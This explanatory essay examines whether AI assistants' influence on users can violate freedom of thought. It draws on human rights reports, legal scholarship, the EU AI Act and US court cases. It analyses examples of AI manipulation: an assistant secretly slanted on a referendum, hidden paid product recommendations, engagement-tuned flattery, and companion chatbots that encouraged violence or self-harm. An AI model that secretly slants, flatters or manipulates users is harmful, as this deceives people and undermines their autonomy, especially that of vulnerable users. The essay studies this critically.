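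The critics think the European Union's Digital Services Act could help. It forbids online platforms to design their sites in ways that deceive users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to fundamental rights, which can include freedom of thought. O'Callaghan and colleagues find the ban on deceptive design hard to apply, and suggest that a principled account of which influences violate freedom of thought would make it clearer. The right doesn't yet have such an account, so for now judges may learn more about manipulation from cases under the Act than from the right.

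Proving a violation would be difficult even with a clear definition. In discussing mental health treatment, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that interfering with people's thoughts could impair their ability to report the interference. They also know of only one questionnaire meant to measure freedom of thought, and they don't consider it credible.

Exaggerated fears could lead to bad laws too. O'Callaghan and colleagues ask whether some concern about brain technology and artificial intelligence resembles earlier moral panics, such as the 1950s panic over gory comic books. Shaheed's report mentions a study in which brain scans identified suicidal thoughts with 91% accuracy, but the study included only 17 people with such thoughts and 17 without. Suppose one person in 100 has suicidal thoughts and the scan is right 91% of the time, both for people who have them and for people who don't.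 Among 1,000 people, it would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about 89. Those errors are a good reason not to punish anyone on the basis of such a scan, but they also show that the scan is far from reliable mind-reading.

Shaheed encouraged the UN human rights system to clarify the right, including through a new general comment. The Human Rights Committee has since turned to freedom of association, and completed the first reading of a draft general comment on it in March 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Call for inputs on the Draft General Comment No. 38* (2026) gives 30 June as the deadline for comments on the draft. The Committee's main guidance on freedom of thought is still its 1993 comment, which is mostly about religion and doesn't mention manipulation.

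## Whether influential AI answers can violate freedom of thought

Courts have said little about freedom of thought, so the argument for applying it to AI answers comes mostly from officials, scholars and lawyers. They disagree about what would count as a violation, and some rely on evidence too weak to support their case.

### The case that they can

*Think Again* (2025) is a policy brief from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It describes thought as both a private inner space and an activity that others should leave unhindered. On this view, an AI system can interfere with thinking even if nobody intends it to. ODIHR argues that when people over-rely on AI, errors and biases in the system distort the information behind their decisions, and automation bias adds to the problem. ODIHR concludes that freedom of thought suffers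 when people find it harder to verify and question a machine's output, even if they still make the final decision.

This argument depends on people accepting wrong answers without checking, and the experiments with planted errors are good evidence that they do. ODIHR makes the broader claim that people generally trust machines more than other people, citing a 2021 BBC article, but the meta-analysis of consumer research found a slight average aversion to AI. ODIHR also describes a "worrying decline" in critical thinking, citing news reports about the essay study with brain recordings and about Microsoft research, apparently the survey of 319 knowledge workers. Neither study established such a decline.

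Rinaldi (2026), in *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, makes a narrower legal argument about the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 9 protects thought absolutely in principle, but in practice it has covered mainly settled religious and philosophical beliefs. If an assistant spends several weeks steering an undecided voter towards one side on nuclear power, she has no settled belief for Article 9 to protect. Rinaldi wants courts to read the article as also protecting the process by which she forms one. Article 10, which includes the freedom to hold opinions, would then protect the stage between private deliberation and speaking out, when she has a tentative view.

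Rinaldi relies on the claims that chatbots adapt to the individual, that users often can't see the chatbots' influence, and that this influence builds up over time. The evidence for these claims is uneven. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point out of 100. Few people noticed the slant of a writing assistant that agreed with them, but about half of those who talked to a slanted chatbot noticed its slant. Nobody has yet tested whether political influence accumulates over months of ordinary use. The effect of a single conversation shrank by more than half within a month, so later conversations would have to make up for that loss before they could add anything.

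The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre worries most about companion AI, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. In an interview, The Breaker's *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation*, she argues that these products infer what is on users' minds from what they say, then use this to draw them in further. She would not accept technology that purports to replace human interaction. In her view, such technology manipulates users more through how it presents itself than through what it says. She doubts that safeguards can prevent this or that vulnerable users take disclaimers seriously.

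Alegre relies mainly on court cases. In one, a man told his AI girlfriend that he was an assassin, and the chatbot responded approvingly. He later broke into Windsor Castle planning to kill the Queen. Such cases show that a chatbot can encourage a dangerous plan, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have gone ahead anyway. Alegre also says companion apps are very addictive, which researchers could test by following new users over time.

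Her line is easier to apply than a general ban on manipulation, but it gives odd results. An app that poses as a friend crosses it even if a lonely adult chose the app knowingly and is better off for it, while a company can secretly slant every political answer without crossing it, as long as its assistant has a flat, mechanical manner.

Martha Minow, a law professor at Harvard, makes the broadest claim. In *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges* (2026), she argues that generative AI and autocratic leaders threaten freedom in similar ways because both make people passive and deferential. For the claim about AI, she cites newspaper articles, including one headlined "The Less You Know About AI, the More You Are Likely to Use It", but using AI more isn't the same as deferring to it more. Her comparison also leaves out a legally important difference. An autocrat can punish people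 who disagree, while someone who ignores a chatbot usually suffers no consequences.

### The four factors applied to four answers

Shaheed's factors for identifying manipulation (consent, concealment, unequal power and harm) are a more careful test, and ODIHR repeats them in its brief. Four invented cases show how well these factors work for AI answers.

In the first case, an assistant makes an honest mistake and tells the man in the grapefruit example that a gap of several hours makes the juice safe. In the second, a company secretly instructs its assistant to favour rent control before a referendum, using only true statements. In the third, a woman asks which pushchair to buy, and the assistant recommends one because the manufacturer has paid for the mention, but doesn't tell her about the payment. In the fourth, a man who has quarrelled with his brother writes to an assistant every night.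 The company has tuned it to keep people chatting, and it keeps telling him that he is right.

| Factor | Honest error | Secret slant | Hidden payment | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | He wanted advice, but not wrong advice | She wanted information, not a campaign | She wanted a good pushchair, not an advert | He enjoys the praise but may not know its purpose |
| Concealment | He can't see the mistake | She can't see what is missing | She can't see the payment | He sees the praise but not the tuning |
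| Unequal power | The company doesn't use its power to push a view | The company promotes one side | The company promotes one product | The company promotes the user's own view |
| Harm | Possibly muscle damage | Possibly a vote she would otherwise have cast differently | Possibly a worse or dearer pushchair | Possibly a lasting rift with his brother |

The honest error is clearly not manipulation, but only because nobody was trying to influence the man. Intent to influence is a condition that must be met before the factors are considered. ODIHR's concealment factor, for example, is whether a reasonable person would have been aware of "the intended influence", which assumes that someone intended one. Counting the factors alone might suggest manipulation, because the man didn't agree to receive wrong advice, couldn't see that it was wrong, and may come to harm. If the company knew about the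 mistake and didn't bother to fix it, he might have a good claim for negligence, which is a different kind of wrong.

ODIHR's worry about plausible but invented answers fits better under the fourth of Shaheed's proposed attributes, the state's duty to create an environment that enables free thought. A government might meet that duty by funding independent tests of AI assistants' accuracy, without accusing anyone of manipulation.

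The secret slant is the clearest case for a violation. As with the secretly reordered search results, the lack of consent, the concealment and the company's power all suggest manipulation. Only the harm is uncertain, because it is hard to say that someone is worse off for voting one way. If the company announced that its assistant supports rent control, the assistant would be more like a newspaper with known politics, and there would be little case for a violation.

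Whether a slant violates freedom of thought is less clear if nobody chose it. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot, for example, still shifted some opinions. To the user, an accidental slant is just like a deliberate one. The factors don't settle whether an accidental slant is a violation, or whether it becomes one once the company has measured it and decided to leave it alone.

In the hidden payment case, the lack of consent and the concealment both suggest manipulation, and a clear label would largely fix both. It is less clear whether choosing a pushchair is important enough to involve an absolute human right. The UN Human Rights Committee says that freedom of thought covers all matters, which presumably includes this choice. But many countries already ban disguised advertising under consumer law, so a court there could decide the case without having to define thought. The case would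 be more serious if a supplement company had paid for the recommendation and the man gave up his simvastatin for the supplement.

The factors conflict when applied to flattery. The man might well choose the flattering assistant even if he knew how it worked. The influence is partly hidden, since people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments judged affirming chatbots to be unbiased. Shaheed's power factor concerns whether the influencer promotes one view and excludes others, but here the view came from the user. The harm could range from a pleasant waste of time to a family breaking apart.

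Whether an influential AI answer violates freedom of thought may depend on the user's age and mental health. ODIHR summarises work by the legal scholars Sjors Ligthart and Naomi van de Pol, who treat children, elderly people and people with mental disabilities as especially vulnerable. It might be permissible for an AI to flatter a novelist who wants encouragement but not a lonely 14-year-old. A company that can't tell which of them is typing would have to either design for the child or collect more personal information to find out users' ages.

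### Everyday influence and an absolute right

Even in the clear case, where an AI's answers are secretly slanted, invoking a right that allows no exceptions may seem excessive. If the right covered every influence on what people think, it would be impossible to respect.

ODIHR accepts that nobody has a right to "immunity" from persuasion. The usual approach is to reserve absolute protection for the most serious interference and leave the rest to rights that allow exceptions, such as privacy. To decide what qualifies, according to ODIHR, scholars suggest considering how severe the mental effects are, whether the method undermines or bypasses a person's control over her thoughts, how vulnerable she is and the context. Indoctrinating a prisoner would easily qualify, but a chatbot that moves users' average opinion by half a point on a five-point scale probably wouldn't, especially if they could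 still hear the other side and change their minds.

However, a small average effect can include large effects on a few people. An average shift of half a point could mean that one user in eight moved the full four points and nobody else moved. Courts judge what happened to particular people, so an experiment that reports only an average can't show that nobody suffered serious interference.

If Article 9 protects the whole process of forming beliefs, as Rinaldi proposes, it covers much more than settled convictions, and much of that process is ordinary influence. Courts would then have to decide which influences damage the integrity of the process. They would need something like the four factors, and would face the same difficulties with accidental slants and flattery.

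### Companies, governments and Khan's report

Another objection is that human rights treaties bind states, while companies run most AI assistants. The voter couldn't take the company to the European Court of Human Rights. She could complain that her government had failed to protect her from the company, but she would have to show what the government should have done.

Irene Khan, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, addressed this imbalance in her final report, which CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* dates to 11 June 2026. Her mandate concerns Article 19 of the Covenant, while Shaheed's concerns Article 18. At a press conference recorded by OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, Khan said that a handful of companies make decisions affecting the rights of billions of people without democratic accountability. She said this challenges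 a system in which states have the main duty to protect rights.

According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, Khan warns in her report that this concentration of power threatens people's ability to form independent opinions. She also warns that chatbots could form manipulative relationships with children. Khan recommends independent regulators, stronger data protection and a duty on companies to check how their products affect human rights. She also wants users to be able to take their data to a competing service. This would make it easier for users to leave an assistant if they notice its slant and dislike it.

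Khan sees no gaps in international human rights law, only a lack of political will to apply it. Rinaldi thinks European courts have left the formation of beliefs largely unprotected. They could both be right, because Khan is describing what the law says and Rinaldi is describing how courts have used it. But even with the political will to apply the law, a judge would still have to decide whether an accidental slant in AI answers counts as manipulation.

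Giving governments more power over AI answers carries the same danger as giving them a duty to help people think. A ministry that can order an assistant to be balanced could use that power to remove criticism of itself. ODIHR mentions concerns about censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek. In such a case, the state may cause the slant that freedom of thought is supposed to prevent.

Khan told reporters that governments, including liberal democracies, often regulate in order to censor. States also disagreed widely about regulation when the Human Rights Council debated her report. GICJ, a human rights group in Geneva, reports that China rejected Khan's criticisms and said that freedom of expression must not become a pretext for undermining national security or social stability. India stressed that states need regulatory tools against disinformation and other online harms. A broad new power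 to correct AI answers would be available to governments with very different ideas of what counts as an error.

One way to reduce the danger is to regulate what companies hide instead of what assistants say. Officials could enforce a rule that companies disclose payments and political instructions without deciding whether rent control works. Khan's independent regulators would also help if they were in fact independent. Rinaldi adds that Articles 9 and 10 should limit governments' responses as well as companies' influence, so a voter could use the same rights against a ministry that rewrote her assistant's answers.

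### The right to receive answers

AI companies have argued in American courts that restricting an assistant's answers violates a different freedom, freedom of speech. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes several such cases. In one, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment in a similar lawsuit, and xAI told a court in Colorado in 2026 that the outputs of its assistant Grok are protected speech.

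Part of this argument doesn't depend on machines having rights. People have a right to seek and receive information, and an assistant may be their best available source. A ban on persuasive AI could have prevented the conversations that durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. It could also stop an adult from choosing an assistant that argues for socialism or Catholicism, as she might choose a newspaper.

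Stanger and Schneier reply that the First Amendment protects expressive choices, and that nobody at the company wrote, read or chose a chatbot's words before they reached the user. They also accuse companies of changing their position to suit the case. In May 2026, Google told a court in Munich that nobody should trust its AI Overviews without checking them. The court provisionally ordered Google to stop showing an Overview that falsely accused two publishers of running scams, and held the company responsible for the summary.

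Google's argument is relevant to the concealment factor, which depends on what a reasonable person would notice. Hardly anyone seems to click on an Overview's links, so very few people may meet a standard of reasonableness that requires checking every AI summary.

The claim that nobody chose the words is weaker when a company has instructed its assistant to take a side. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution protects a platform's selection of content when the selection follows the platform's own editorial standards. The court did not decide whether the same protection covers an algorithm that responds only to users' preferences. If judges extend this reasoning to chatbots, the secret slant could receive more protection than the flattery, because the slant expresses the company's opinion while the flattery only repeats the user's. This ranking is almost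 the opposite of the one the four factors give.

Disclosure is one way to resolve this conflict. If the company has to reveal that it favours rent control, it can keep expressing that view, and the voter learns more than before. Stanger and Schneier propose mandatory disclosure for machine-generated political messages. They would also make companies liable for their systems' outputs unless a human adopts the words as their own. But in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions. Disclosure may therefore satisfy the law but do little to protect the voter's judgement.

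### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The European Union has the most direct legal rule on manipulation by AI. Article 5 of its AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). One ban covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the law firm Wiggin, it applies only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour or has that effect, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

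The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the company need not have intended to manipulate anyone. This is a little hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully", but it may mean that a system tuned to keep people chatting could use manipulative techniques even if its designers wanted only to raise usage figures. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans run to more than 100 pages but don't bind the courts.

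The ban is much narrower than the right to freedom of thought. It concerns behaviour, so it would not cover an answer that changed only what someone believed. It also requires significant harm, which a violation of freedom of thought may not.

The honest error involves no manipulative technique, and a slightly worse pushchair is hardly a significant harm. The secret slant may well be deceptive and change how people vote, but a court would have to decide whether voting differently is a significant harm to the voter or anyone else. Flattery is the most likely of the four cases to break the rule, if it leads someone to harm himself or cut off his family.

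A second ban applies to systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. EPR, a European network of disability services, lists age, disability and a specific socio-economic situation as the vulnerabilities the ban covers. A chatbot that exploited a teenager's inexperience could fall under this ban. Loneliness isn't on the list, so a lonely adult would probably have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

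Article 14 explicitly addresses automation bias, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a university place. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. This would help an official who uses software to assess asylum claims, but not the grapefruit man, because an ordinary chat assistant usually isn't a high-risk system and nobody has appointed him to oversee it.

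Article 14 does not yet apply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists human oversight among the postponed duties and puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

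The Omnibus also added two bans to Article 5, on sexual images of people who haven't consented and on child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Cuatrecasas reports no change to the ban on manipulation.

Systems intended to influence how people vote also count as high-risk. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose mainly by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that secretly slanted a general assistant to sway votes wouldn't mention that purpose in any of them, so it might avoid duties that the provider of an openly political chatbot would have to meet.

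### What someone would have to prove

The rules require different kinds of evidence. Khan's report is not binding, so her recommendations in the table represent rules that countries might adopt in future.

| Rule | What someone would have to show | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought | Impermissible influence on someone's thinking, by a state or because a state failed to prevent it | The assistant's instructions, what the user knew, and what the state knew and did |
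| AI Act, ban on manipulation | A manipulative or deceptive technique, distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm | Company records, experiments that measure decisions, and records of injuries or losses |
| AI Act, human oversight (not yet in force) | A high-risk system whose design doesn't help its overseers guard against automation bias | Technical documents, and tests in which overseers face planted errors |
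| Khan's recommendations | A company that failed to assess and reduce risks to human rights | The company's risk assessments, and what it did about them |

Proving that an assistant changed one particular person's mind would be very difficult, even with a good experiment. In Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said afterwards that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. If the assistant moved nobody in the other direction, the chance that it changed the answer of any one person who said this is

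(45 − 35) ÷ 45 ≈ 22%

Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a chance above 50%. The favourable assistant would have had to raise the share from 35% to more than 70% to meet that standard. Someone who sued on this evidence alone would lose, even though the assistant had clearly changed many people's answers. She would need evidence about herself, such as a record of her opinion before she used the assistant.

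A regulator has an easier task because the AI Act's ban on manipulation covers effects on groups as well as individuals, and harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has happened. An effect on ten extra people in every 100 could therefore be good evidence of distorted behaviour, if the experiment measured a decision instead of an opinion. The regulator would still have to prove the other elements of the ban, including the harm.

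Experiments and audits can reveal a slant, but they can't easily show whether anyone intended it. To establish intent, an investigator needs the company's instructions to the model, its training choices and perhaps its staff's emails. The Omnibus makes this evidence easier to obtain in Europe. Cuatrecasas reports that the EU's AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would include the best-known chat assistants. The AI Office can demand information, inspect a company's premises and impose fines.

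A user has none of these powers. Alegre thinks the biggest gap in protection is access to justice, because people often can't afford a lawsuit or the risk of losing one. This gap matters most for small harms that affect many people. Nobody is likely to hire a lawyer because hidden influence affected their choice of pushchair or their vote, even if the same influence reached a million other users. Most of those users would never learn that they had grounds to sue.
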